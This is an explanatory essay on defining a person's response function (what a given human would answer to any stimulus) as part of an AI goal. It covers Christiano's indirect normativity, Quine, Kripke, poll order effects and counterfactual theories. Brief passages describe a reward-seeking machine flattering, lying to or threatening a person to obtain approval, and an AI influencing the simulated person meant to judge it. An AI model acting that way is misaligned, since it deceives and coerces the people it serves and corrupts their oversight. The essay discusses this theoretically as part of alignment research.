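# Defining a person's answers as a mathematical function: what this human would say if presented with a given stimulus

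## The idea and where it comes from

A person's *response function* is a mathematical function that takes any stimulus and returns what that person would say if presented with it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, became interested in these functions from 2011 on, because a precisely defined person seemed usable as part of a precisely defined goal. Some of the difficulties are much older. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a claim true when it concerns an event that never happens.

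Suppose Anna Keller, a retired pharmacist, opens an e-mail at nine in the morning asking whether the council should close the high street to cars on Saturdays. The sender wants a reply within the hour, and she sends back three sentences against the closure before ten. Both the question and the reply are strings of characters. A function is a rule that pairs each permitted input with one output, so we can imagine a function H whose inputs are all the messages that e-mail could have contained and whose output for each is the reply Anna would have sent by ten. Her actual reply is the value of H for the message she received.

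The other values of H are the replies Anna would have written to messages she never got. If the e-mail had asked about Sundays or about God, or had contained four hundred pages of traffic statistics, she would have written something, even if only to ask who was behind it, and H has to include that reply too. Nobody can find all these values by asking her, because answering the first question would change her state before she read the second. Each hypothetical e-mail therefore has to reach the same *snapshot* of Anna, in her kitchen at nine o'clock and in exactly the same state. A ringing telephone might also have changed her three sentences without changing her mind, so it is better for H to return probabilities, such as a 95% chance that she opposes the closure, than one fixed text.

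The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses much the same structure in his post *implementing our considered judgment*. Questions and answers are files of at most one gigabyte on a particular computer, and the person has a few days to answer each question. Christiano holds the person and the surroundings fixed, describing "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question each time.

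### Why a goal might refer to a person's answers

An AI system that pursues a goal needs some way to rank outcomes. The textbook form is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and somebody has to supply it. In its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, counted the formal specification of beneficial goals among three "formidable challenges". It argued that artificial agents would not develop fairness or compassion by themselves and that most goals would set an agent against human interests. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* attributes the difficulty to human values being complex and hard to specify. In the case of Anna's high street, a rule that only minimises traffic deaths closes every road in the county. If the rule also counts the shopkeepers' takings, it still neglects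 people who cannot walk far, and if it counts them too, it neglects the fire brigade. A strong optimiser may completely sacrifice whatever the rule leaves out for a small gain in what it includes.

Anna could not write the rule either, but she can often recognise a bad plan when she sees one. If people are better at judging cases than at stating principles, a goal might refer to the judgements they would give rather than to principles. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares the machine to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. There is still a fact about what she needs, and the helper can act on a best guess while finding out more. Bostrom calls the general strategy *indirect normativity*. Pablo's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly,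 for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

Why refer to what she *would* say, when she is there and says things? A machine that scores a point each time Anna utters the word "good" has a reason to flatter her, lie to her or threaten her until she utters it. *Superintelligence 21* contrasts this with a machine that treats her words as clues to something else it cares about. Tricking her gains the second machine nothing, because a word obtained by a trick is a worse clue. One reader of the notes objected that a system which infers its goal from labelled examples cannot tell these two goals apart, since "whatever makes Anna say good" fits every example as well as the intended goal does. The objection is a fair one, and it is an argument for writing the definition down instead of hoping that the examples convey it. A goal that refers to H, with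 the snapshot in the past, is out of reach of threats: nothing a machine does to Anna on Tuesday alters what she would have replied on Monday at nine. (It is not out of reach of rhetoric. A machine that chooses the stimulus can still choose the file that would talk her round.)

### Christiano's goal of 2012

Christiano came to this idea from theoretical computer science. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), posted on 15 December, he examined what can go wrong when someone tries to specify a human mathematically by looking for a short description. Four months later, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), he built a goal on such a specification. He claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that the goal does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when a machine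 pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

The construction has two components. One is H, a mathematical description of a particular human brain, defined as the simplest model that matches detailed recordings of that brain. "Simplest" refers to *program length*, the number of bits in a program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin tosses. The *universal prior* turns program length into probabilities by giving every program that could generate the data a weight that halves with each extra bit. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

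The hope is that the shortest program is an *emulation*, one that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by modelling its parts. For example, a program can emulate a pocket calculator by tracking the voltage in every transistor, or it can reproduce the calculator's behaviour without emulation by just doing the sums. Christiano had already raised doubts in 2011 about whether the shortest program would be anything like a model of the person.

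The other component, T, defines how a computer with no limit on speed or memory would respond to what someone types, so nobody has to build one. A Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) or a version of Python with unlimited memory will do. H and T then exchange messages, which puts the hypothetical person at a terminal that can run any program. Christiano expected that the person's first acts would include making a pleasant place to work and finding company, which could be copies of themself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. They then take as long as they need to work out what should be done. The process ends by outputting a number, and the AI's only goal is to make that number high.

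Oddly, an action on Earth could affect the result of a fixed calculation through T. With unlimited computing power, the hypothetical person can simulate worlds like this one, find the AI in them, watch what it does and even how it reasons about them, and set the number accordingly. An AI that understood this would expect a higher number if it behaved as the person would wish. Summaries tend to simplify this. In *Superintelligence 21*, for example, the virtual human reports a value function and the AI maximises it.

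Readers objected that a person shut up for a century with one moral question might go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would control their own surroundings, but he granted that somebody who discovers infinitely powerful computers will realise that they are in a hypothetical situation and may revise their views on how much hypothetical people matter. They might then direct the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the biological ones. Small early choices could also compound until the outcome was close to arbitrary. If the person at the terminal judges the AI by modelling it, the AI's dispositions affect the verdict, so the AI could influence the person who is supposed to be directing it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a sceptical essay, argues that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of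 how long to run the simulation. It doubts that any human has strong enough intuitions to answer the second question, though it allows that the simulated person's moral views might settle down in the long run.

Nearly all of these objections concern the long stay at the terminal. They would still apply even if H were perfectly well defined, and one can drop T and keep H.

### What "without idealisation" excludes

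*Idealisation* means replacing what a person would say with what they would say if they were wiser, better informed or had far more time. Christiano's 2012 goal idealises extensively, but it does this through T. H describes an ordinary person as they were when recorded, including any tiredness or irritation.

Some philosophers idealise a person's attitudes to explain what is valuable for that person. *On the limits of idealized values* examines one such view, idealising subjectivism, on which a thing is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it in idealised circumstances. The essay is wary of the view, since a person's hypothetical selves have only the authority that the person decides to give them. Defining an unidealised response function involves no claim about value. If Anna would write "Sydney" when asked for the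 capital of Australia, a correct definition of H returns "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra.

The rule settles some questions that are awkward for the more ambitious project of using a brain model to discover what is right. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* discusses whether such a model should include hunger. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to go hungry seems to be part of what grounds human sympathy, which is a reason to keep it. On this argument, every such simplification is a hidden ethical decision, which is a strong objection to the project. For an unidealised H, the hunger stays in if Anna had skipped breakfast by nine o'clock. The drawback is that H then gives the answers she would give when hungry.

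Christiano's *implementing our considered judgment* formally distinguishes a person's actual answers from an idealisation of their judgment. Let J be a function that the person may consult while working on a question, and let R[J] be the function that returns what the person then writes at the end of the few days. Christiano defines the person's considered judgment as a J for which J = R[J], so that further reflection with its help changes nothing. R describes the person as they are, but with access to J, and H is the same kind of function as R, whereas J is an idealisation. Idealising a person's judgment doesn't guarantee wisdom either. Christiano remarks that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction.

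The restriction still allows long and informative stimuli, such as a file that explains the traffic statistics to Anna. It rules out definitions that change Anna herself, for example by giving her a statistician's training before she opens the file.

### Defining, computing and having beliefs

Nobody could run Christiano's 2012 definition, and he never meant anyone to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining n as the number of primes less than 2^(2^100). That takes one line, and n has exactly one value, since every whole number either is prime or is not. But computing n is hopeless, because the bound has about 4 × 10^29 decimal digits, and even the fastest known exact methods need a number of steps that grows roughly with the bound's square root, which has half as many digits.

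Yet mathematicians know a good deal about n. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes below a large x is close to x divided by its natural logarithm. Here the logarithm is about 8.8 × 10^29, and the estimate is off by only about one part in 10^30. A laptop can therefore print the first twenty-odd digits of n, although no existing computer could store the whole number. But nobody can tell whether n is odd. The definition of n already settles the question, and no experiment on the outside world bears on it, but nobody has computed the answer, so it is sensible to give "n is odd" a probability of one half. This kind of uncertainty about a mathematical fact is called *logical uncertainty*. One easy way to model it, described in a document that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, is to write down claims about what computer programs do and reason about those claims with probabilities.

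The same three tasks arise for H, and people often confuse them. Defining H means specifying what makes an answer correct. Computing H means producing the probabilities for a given stimulus. Anna's sister can predict Anna's answers without doing either, and she has good reason to be very confident that Anna opposes the closure. Nobody can emulate a brain, which rules out computing H that way but doesn't make H meaningless. A good predictor doesn't define H, either. If a program trained on Anna's letters predicts "against" where she would have written "for", the program is wrong, which is possible only if something other than the program determines the right answer.

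An exact definition of a person's answers doesn't tell us what those answers are, and assuming that it does is the confusion that matters most for alignment. Christiano hoped that a capable AI could reason about the hypothetical person much as people can, if necessary by watching people or asking them. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that the person at the terminal would disapprove of torture. Critics doubted from the start that an AI could do this, and he later counted it as a basic concern himself. No theorem about Anna is as precise as the prime number theorem, but Anna, unlike a number, can answer questions by e-mail.

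A system can use Anna's e-mails only if it recognises them as evidence about H, which depends on its *ontology*, the set of things and variables it uses to model the world. A postal database represents Anna as an address, a model of drug dosage represents her as a body weight and a rate of kidney function, and a physics simulation represents her as about 10^28 unlabelled atoms. The simulation might predict every movement of her fingers on the keys without containing any variable that corresponds to "Anna's answer", so its designers would have to identify her answer in the simulation before they could define a goal in terms of it.

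## What the function takes in and what it gives out

The simplest way to record a person's answers is a table with questions in the left column and answers in the right. In Anna's table, the answer to "Should the council close the high street to cars on Saturdays?" is "no". Mathematically, the table is a function H: Q → A, where Q is a set of questions and A is a set of possible answers.

This table fails when rewording a question changes the answer. Anna likes pedestrians, so she might well reply "yes" if asked by e-mail whether the council should "give the high street back to pedestrians" on Saturdays, which is the same policy in different words. If both e-mails belong to the same row, the row needs two incompatible entries. The left column therefore has to list exact stimuli, including the wording, the sender's name and any attachments. The map becomes H: X → A, where X is a set of stimuli.

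Christiano's *implementing our considered judgment* limits files to one gigabyte, which gives an idea of how large X is. One gigabyte is eight billion bits, so there are roughly 2^(8,000,000,000) such files, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The table is finite but too large to write out, so a definition of H has to be a rule that determines every row without listing them.

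Nearly all of those files are gibberish. Christiano warns that a machine that answers 99.999% of randomly chosen questions correctly may therefore be useless, because at least that share of all possible questions is meaningless and the machine could fail on every question anyone would care to ask. "This program agrees with H on almost all inputs" is a very weak claim unless it specifies which inputs count. Christiano also wonders what a person would do after flipping 100,000 coins and finding that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method. The person might rightly suspect that something odd was going on. A person can thus answer the same file differently depending on where it seems to come from, so a definition of H has to specify how the file reaches Anna as well as what it contains.

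### Probabilities in place of single answers

A table with one answer per stimulus can't represent the effect of accidents such as the ringing telephone, so H has to return probabilities. H(a | x) is the probability that Anna gives answer a when presented with stimulus x, and for each x these probabilities add up to one over all answers in A. The type of the function is now H: X → Δ(A), where Δ(A) is the set of all probability distributions over A.

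A has to cover every way Anna's hour could end, including silence, for the probabilities to add up to one. If she has a 2% chance of falling asleep in her chair and A contains only written replies, her probabilities add up to 98%. An empty file can stand for silence. Any one exact text is improbable, since she could word her three sentences in thousands of ways. The 95% chance that she opposes the closure is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express opposition. Somebody has to decide which texts those are, because H doesn't include that classification. Some texts are hard to classify, such as "I suppose so, if the traders can stand it".

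The source of the probabilities depends on how much the definition holds fixed. If it fixed every atom in Anna's kitchen and the street outside, and physics were deterministic, each stimulus would have exactly one outcome and every probability would be 0 or 1. A definition that fixes Anna's own state, the room, the computer and the deadline, but not whether the telephone rings, spreads the probability over several answers. The coarser description is usually better, because H then doesn't depend on incidental details such as a passing lorry.

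### Order effects and changed answers

So far, H(a | x) does not include when the stimulus arrives. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people, in separate questions, whether US President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report that 50% said yes for Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second.

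With about 500 people in each half, chance would typically produce differences of two or three points, so the order very probably mattered. We can't tell from the poll whose answers changed, since each person answered in only one order. But if the eight-point drop is representative, at least 8% of people would judge Gore differently after answering a question about Clinton. The share may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

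Question order affects answers in different ways, so no single correction would undo all of its effects. The gap between Clinton and Gore shrank from 18 points to 3 when each came second, but the gap between the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole widened in a 1995 poll. In 1999 Gallup asked whether Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, two baseball players who had been involved in gambling scandals, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Each player got less support when the question about him came second. Among people who said yes or no, support fell from 66% to 54% for Rose and from 48% to 36% for Jackson. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked just after a question about President George W. Bush, compared with 78% without that question.

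Wang and Busemeyer's model borrows the probability rules of quantum mechanics, in which measuring one quantity can disturb another. It predicts that the share of people who say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other is the same whichever question comes first. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two shares were 22.1% and 22.5%. According to Inside Science, the prediction held across 70 surveys wherever the two questions came back to back. It failed in the poll about the baseball players, where the shares were 34% and 19%. Wang and Busemeyer expected this because the pollsters had reminded people of the charges against each player before asking about him.

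Even a perfect symmetry would not be enough to work out the answers in one order from those in the other. Two yes/no questions have four combinations of answers whose shares add up to one, so describing each order takes three numbers, and the symmetry supplies only one of them. The baseball poll also shows that remarks other than questions can change the answers, so a list of the questions would leave out part of the stimulus.

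Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, took it as a basic property of opinion polling that, for a large class of questions, a person will give the same answer again, whatever comes in between. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this on 325 people from an online work platform. Each participant rated an issue from 0 to 100, such as approval of President Obama, then rated a related issue, such as satisfaction with the country, and then rated the original issue again. There were twelve such pairs, and each took less than a minute. Participants also had to memorise three-digit numbers, a task meant to stop them from recalling their earlier rating.

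The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each participant's twelve changes, which measures how widely the changes varied. It averaged about 10 points, but was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. Someone who moves from 70 to 60 still approves of Obama, and Busemeyer and Wang's model predicts that people rarely cross the midpoint of the scale, so coarse answers such as "approve" are probably more stable than exact ratings.

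The 10 points are not a clean measure of chance, however. The repeated question reminded participants of what they had just been thinking about and asked for their view "at this moment", which practically invites a new answer. No comparison group answered the same question twice in a row with nothing in between. A rating might have moved because the participant's answers vary by chance even in a fixed state, or because the question in between had changed the participant's state. For H these are different things: chance widens the distribution for one state, and a change of state puts a new distribution in its place. No experiment on real people can fully separate them, since a repeated question always meets a person who has already answered it once. (The same instability limits how accurate any predictor of people's answers can be.)

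### Histories and fresh starts

H therefore needs the person's state as an input. Let s be a snapshot of Anna and e the setting, meaning the room, the computer, the deadline and the way the file arrives. The full form is H(a | x, s, e), the probability that Anna, starting from s in setting e, answers a when presented with x. In the Gallup poll, a person who has just said that Gore is trustworthy is in a different state from one who has just picked up the telephone, so the function can return different probabilities for them without contradiction.

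One way to handle a series of questions is to let H take the whole history, x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂ and so on up to the latest stimulus, and return the probabilities of the next answer. The history has to include Anna's replies as well as the questions, because she may be reluctant to be hard on Clinton after vouching for Gore. This matches how conversations work, but it makes the number of possible inputs very large. Twenty questions can be asked in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, before counting the possible replies.

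The alternative is to start afresh from the same snapshot for every stimulus, as Christiano does. One question then follows another only if the definer wants it to. This loses little, because a single file can contain the Gore question followed by the Clinton question, and Anna can answer with a file containing both replies. If the next question should depend on what she says, x can be an interactive program. Starting afresh is simpler and seems better for most purposes.

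Presenting each stimulus separately can make a person's answers less coherent. Anna might approve every item on the council's spending list if each one reached her by itself at nine o'clock, but also reject the tax that would pay for them. If she had seen the items in a row, she might have noticed the total. An unidealised H includes all the approvals and the rejection of the tax, as well as whatever she would say to a file that sets them side by side.

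Even with a fresh start, H depends on what Anna experienced before the snapshot. If she read at ten to nine that a car had knocked down a child in the high street, that news affects every value of H for that morning. Something always comes just before a snapshot, so the choice of snapshot matters. Someone defining H could make it depend less on one morning's news by averaging over all the mornings of a month, although the averaged probabilities might not match Anna's on any of them.

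Each snapshot also happens only once, so we can observe at most one sample from one row of the table. This raises the separate problem of what makes a claim about any other row true.

### Quine's stimulus meaning

W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, came close to this construction in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. The linguist suspects that "gavagai" goes with rabbits, asks "Gavagai?" in many different situations, and notes whether a speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of the sentence as a pair of classes. One class contains all the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent, and the other contains all those that would prompt dissent.

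For Quine, a stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye from the time a blindfold comes off until it goes back on. He chose light instead of rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. He tied stimulus meaning to a speaker, a date and a maximum length of stimulation in seconds, much as H is tied to a snapshot and a size limit. He also insisted that a stimulation is a repeatable form, like a tune, and not a dated event, because most of the stimulations in the class never happen and it makes no sense to form a class of events that never took place. Similarly, x is a string of characters that Anna could receive, whether or not anyone ever sends it.

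Quine's exact test for whether a stimulation prompts assent involves asking the speaker the same question twice. The speaker must dissent after some other stimulation, then assent when asked again after the stimulation being tested. Quine needed this to filter out standing opinions. A man who believes that his friend is away hunting a giraffe will say so all day, whatever he is looking at. But the polls suggest that answering once can change the next answer, so the test mixes the effect of the stimulation with that of the earlier question. Starting from the same snapshot of the speaker each time avoids this, because one can compare the answers after the two stimulations without having asked the speaker before.

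Quine also saw that a speaker's private knowledge affects the answers. A speaker may assent on seeing only a movement in the grass because he saw rabbits there earlier, or because he recognises a local fly that stays near rabbits. Quine wanted to use stimulus meaning to define when two sentences mean the same, and the influence of private knowledge counted against this. It is not a problem for H, which is meant to describe one person, including everything that person happens to know.

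### Mistakes and finite dispositions

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument against deriving what a person means from their answers, and attributes it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The argument opposes the view that a person's dispositions determine what they mean. A glass is disposed to shatter if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, on this view, someone means addition by "+" if they would give the sum when asked.

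The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out several objections, one of which is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so the person has no disposition to add them. Kripke's sceptic defines a rival to addition that gives the ordinary sum for all numbers the person can add and 5 for all others. Everything the person is disposed to say fits addition and the rival equally well.

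Another objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her answers settle what she means, she means some other function and has made no mistake. Kripke thought nearly all the objections came down to the point that a disposition describes what a person will say, whereas meaning concerns what they ought to say.

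Defenders of the dispositional view may reply that a person would give the right sums under ideal conditions, such as having a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke answered that nobody knows what a person stuffed with extra brain matter would do, and that she might go mad. If the conditions instead include that she can carry out her intention to add, they assume what needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that some sums would require a brain the size of the universe, and that no possible situation close to ours contains a person with one.

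The philosophers Martin and Heil point out that this argument assumes a disposition amounts to a statement about what would happen, which there are independent reasons to doubt. Warren instead builds the disposition to add out of simpler ones and looks at what a person does in normal situations. The simpler ones might be dispositions to add two digits and to carry a one, which don't require a vast brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone still has to say which situations are normal without assuming that the person means addition. Guardo accepts that dispositions set no standard of correctness and proposes to revise the notion of meaning so that it doesn't need one.

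We can define an unidealised H without settling this dispute, because the definition involves no claim about what anybody means. H includes people's mistakes, as with Anna's "Sydney", so for the woman with the odd sums it returns 10, 11 and 12 with high probability. H also includes what she would write if the file told her to check her sums with a calculator, and in practice those answers are often enough to show that she had slipped. They would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can interpret the corrected answers in deviant ways too. If his argument is sound, it limits what we can infer from H about a person's meanings, but it doesn't show that H lacks values.

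Human finitude is less of a problem for the definition if the deadline stays in it. Suppose a file asks Anna to add two numbers of 400 million digits each. A defender of the dispositional view needs her to produce the sum, but H only has to cover what she writes by ten o'clock, which probably won't be the sum. A gigabyte of plain text contains about 170 million words, and at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, she would need nearly four years to read it. In her hour she could read less than a ten-thousandth of it. If two files look the same in everything she could call up on the screen before ten, H must give them the same probabilities, even if they differ elsewhere. This would hold even if files could be of any length.

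The problem returns if the function is defined as what Anna would say *after reading the whole file*. To finish a long enough file, she would have to live for thousands of years, and Kripke's doubts about the enlarged brain apply fully to someone who lives that long.

Stimuli that would injure or kill Anna need no special treatment. A flashing screen might cause a seizure, in which case H returns whatever she had typed by then, or the empty file if she had typed nothing. H has this value even if nobody ever shows her the screen, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Quine allowed for a similar case, in which a stimulation shocks the speaker out of his wits and so prompts neither assent nor dissent. If A contains only texts, however, H can return the same empty file for a message that bores Anna and for one that kills her. Distinguishing these cases requires outputs in A that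 record more than what she writes.

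## What "if presented with" means

All but one row in Anna Keller's table describe what would have happened if a different message had reached her at nine o'clock on Monday. People understand such statements easily in daily life, but it is harder to say exactly what makes one true, and different accounts of what makes it true give H different values.

English has two kinds of "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates them with the murder of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as we know, since Oswald seems to have acted alone. We judge the first sentence by adding a piece of information to what we know and seeing what follows, and the second by imagining a change in the events and working out its consequences.

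It is often unclear how large a change to imagine. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* describes a murder trial in which a journalist blurts out that the accused was in a street brawl, and the judge tells the jury to act as if he hadn't been in one. The jury could imagine that the brawl never happened, but then the accused might never have met the victim, and there might be no trial. Or they could imagine only that the journalist kept quiet, which would leave everything else in the courtroom the same. The judge presumably means something close to the second, but doesn't say so.

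The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in 1947. A dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only because there is oxygen in the room and not much wind. We hold those facts fixed when we imagine striking the match, but we can't hold all the facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman saw that the obvious rule, keeping the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, explains one counterfactual using another.

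### Nearest worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the account of counterfactuals that is probably still the most popular in philosophy. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how close they are to the actual world. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer than any world where A holds and C does not. It also counts as true if A holds in no world under consideration. As long as worlds don't get closer and closer without end, the sentence is true exactly when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds.

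Let A be "the nine o'clock e-mail asks about Sundays" and C be "Anna writes back against the closure". We then check what Anna writes in the closest worlds where she gets the Sunday e-mail. The result depends on what "closest" means. In 1973 Lewis proposed that closeness is overall similarity in the everyday sense, and two years later Kit Fine found a counterexample. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button for a nuclear launch, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more similar to ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war, so Lewis's proposal makes the statement false.

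The same difficulty would ruin H. Suppose Anna gets the Sunday e-mail and, by chance, types the same three sentences about Saturdays that she really sent. The council receives the same reply, and the rest of the week goes much as it did. That world is more like ours than one where she writes something new, so overall similarity would bias all her hypothetical replies towards the real one.

Lewis replaced it in 1979 with a list of priorities. The first is to avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to maximize the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the closest Sunday world matches the actual one until shortly before nine, when a small violation changes a word in the e-mail, and the laws determine what happens afterward.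 The fluke would require another violation and would gain only approximate similarity.

This works well for one word but less well for four hundred pages of traffic statistics, which no tiny violation in a mail server could produce. The ranking therefore favours a small change further back, perhaps in the sender's mind on Sunday morning, after which the sender spends the day collecting figures. But the sender might then mention the project to Anna on Sunday evening, and she would not be in the same state at nine. To keep the snapshot fixed, the definition has to include it in the condition: "if Anna were in state s at nine and this file arrived".

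Several worlds can also be equally close on Lewis's version, though not on Stalnaker's. If Anna writes "for" in some of them and "against" in others, neither "she would write 'for'" nor "she would write 'against'" is true. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance that all the air in a room will end up outside it, so it isn't strictly true that you would breathe normally if you were in your office. Neither point is a serious problem for H, because H returns probabilities. If Anna has a 95% chance of opposing the closure, H assigns 95% to that answer, and it assigns a tiny probability to her suffocating at her desk.

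### Intervening in a causal model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, and independently the philosophers Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, developed tools that don't rely on similarity. They start from a *causal model*, which consists of variables, an equation for how each variable depends on others, and values that satisfy the equations. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, we perform an *intervention*, written do(x). We delete the equation that normally determines the variable, set its value by hand, and recompute only the variables that depend on it. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds after the intervention.

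A small model of Anna's morning has five variables: the sender's plans P, the message X, Anna's state S at nine, whether the telephone rings T, and her reply R. There are two equations that matter:

X := f(P)
R := g(X, S, T)

To ask about Sundays, we delete the equation for X, put in the Sunday message and recompute R. The sender's plans stay as they were, and so does Anna's state at nine. With the setting e built into the model, H becomes

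H(a | x, s, e) = P(R = a | do(X = x), S = s).

Replacing a question inside a model of the world and then running the model forward is the same operation. Nobody has to explain how the new message got there, so inserting four hundred pages is no harder than inserting one word.

We still have to choose whether to keep the telephone variable T at its actual value or let it vary. The American philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed that if you decline to bet on a coin and it lands heads, people will say you would have won by betting on heads. They hold the toss fixed, although it came after your decision. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. In a causal model, the toss stays the same because it doesn't depend on the bet. If Anna's telephone did ring at twenty past nine, keeping T at that value gives the reply she would have sent that morning, with the interruption. Letting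 T vary with its usual probabilities gives a reply that doesn't depend on the accident, which is what H is meant to return.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most interventionist accounts can handle only simple conditions, such as setting one or several variables to particular values. This is a serious limitation for a general theory of "if", but not for defining H, which only requires setting one message. *Interventionist counterfactuals*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, calls the relationship between the interventionist account and Lewis's important and under-explored. For Anna's e-mail, the two accounts agree once we add the snapshot to Lewis's condition.

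A more serious objection is that the equation for R already contains what we wanted to define. The function g specifies how Anna's reply depends on the message, so it is her response function. Philosophers have raised the same worry about causal models in general, since it is unclear whether anyone can interpret the equations without relying on counterfactuals. An intervention specifies what to hold fixed and what to recompute, but g has to come from another source, such as the laws of physics together with a description of Anna's brain, or a program fitted to recordings of her.

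### A doctor who asks the right patients

Intervening on a variable is different from learning its value. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are in pain. A doctor asks 90% of the patients in pain and 10% of the others whether anything hurts, and patients say yes exactly when they are in pain. If there are 1,000 patients, she asks 180 of the 200 in pain and 80 of the other 800. Of the 260 patients she asks, 180, or 69%, say yes.

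What would happen if she asked everyone? The question doesn't hurt anybody, so 200 of the 1,000 would say yes. In symbols,

P(yes | asked) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69

P(yes | do(asked)) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20.

The 69% is high because the doctor can see who looks ill. Among the 740 patients she passes over, only 20, or less than 3%, would have said yes.

Lewis's account also gives 20%, provided that we avoid *backtracking*, which means reasoning from an event back to its usual cause. Suppose the doctor walks past a comfortable patient. In the closest world where she stops and asks, her choice is different but his body is the same, so he says no. Lewis's priorities keep the past as it was, so they normally exclude the backtracking argument that if she had asked him, it would have been because he was in pain.

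If the snapshot of a patient includes only the fact that he is in this hospital, H should return 20%. If it includes his whole body, H should return 100% or 0%, depending on whether he is in pain. H should never return 69%. That figure is right for a nurse who follows the doctor round and bets on the next answer, but it depends on the doctor's habits as well as on the patients. If the hospital replaced the doctor with a machine that asked everyone, 69% would be wrong, even though the patients were the same. This matters because anyone who uses H wants to know how a person would respond to stimuli that someone else picks for new reasons. For the same reason, records of past conversations are misleading when the people who asked the questions knew whom to ask.

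### Finks, masks and the conditional fallacy

H records what Anna would say if presented with each stimulus, which is not always what she is disposed to say, in the sense in which a glass is disposed to break. Many philosophers long accepted the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. C. B. Martin showed that a thing can have the disposition without the conditional being true, and the reverse.

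Martin imagined an *electro-fink*, a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire is dead, yet it would conduct electricity if touched. On a reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire go dead at the first touch, so the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. The conditional is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition (Schrenk 2010, *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*). *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) gives a fast circuit-breaker as the everyday version of the reverse cycle. The breaker cuts the current before it can electrocute anyone, and it needn't be instantaneous as long as it acts before the process is complete.

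A question can work in the same way. Suppose Anna opposes the closure at nine o'clock, and the e-mail asks whether her former customers in wheelchairs should be able to cross the high street safely. She hadn't thought of them, and by half past nine she is in favour. H returns "in favour", which is what she would write but not the opinion she held before the e-mail came. Shortening the deadline from an hour to ten seconds would leave less time for such changes, but it would also make her answers hastier.

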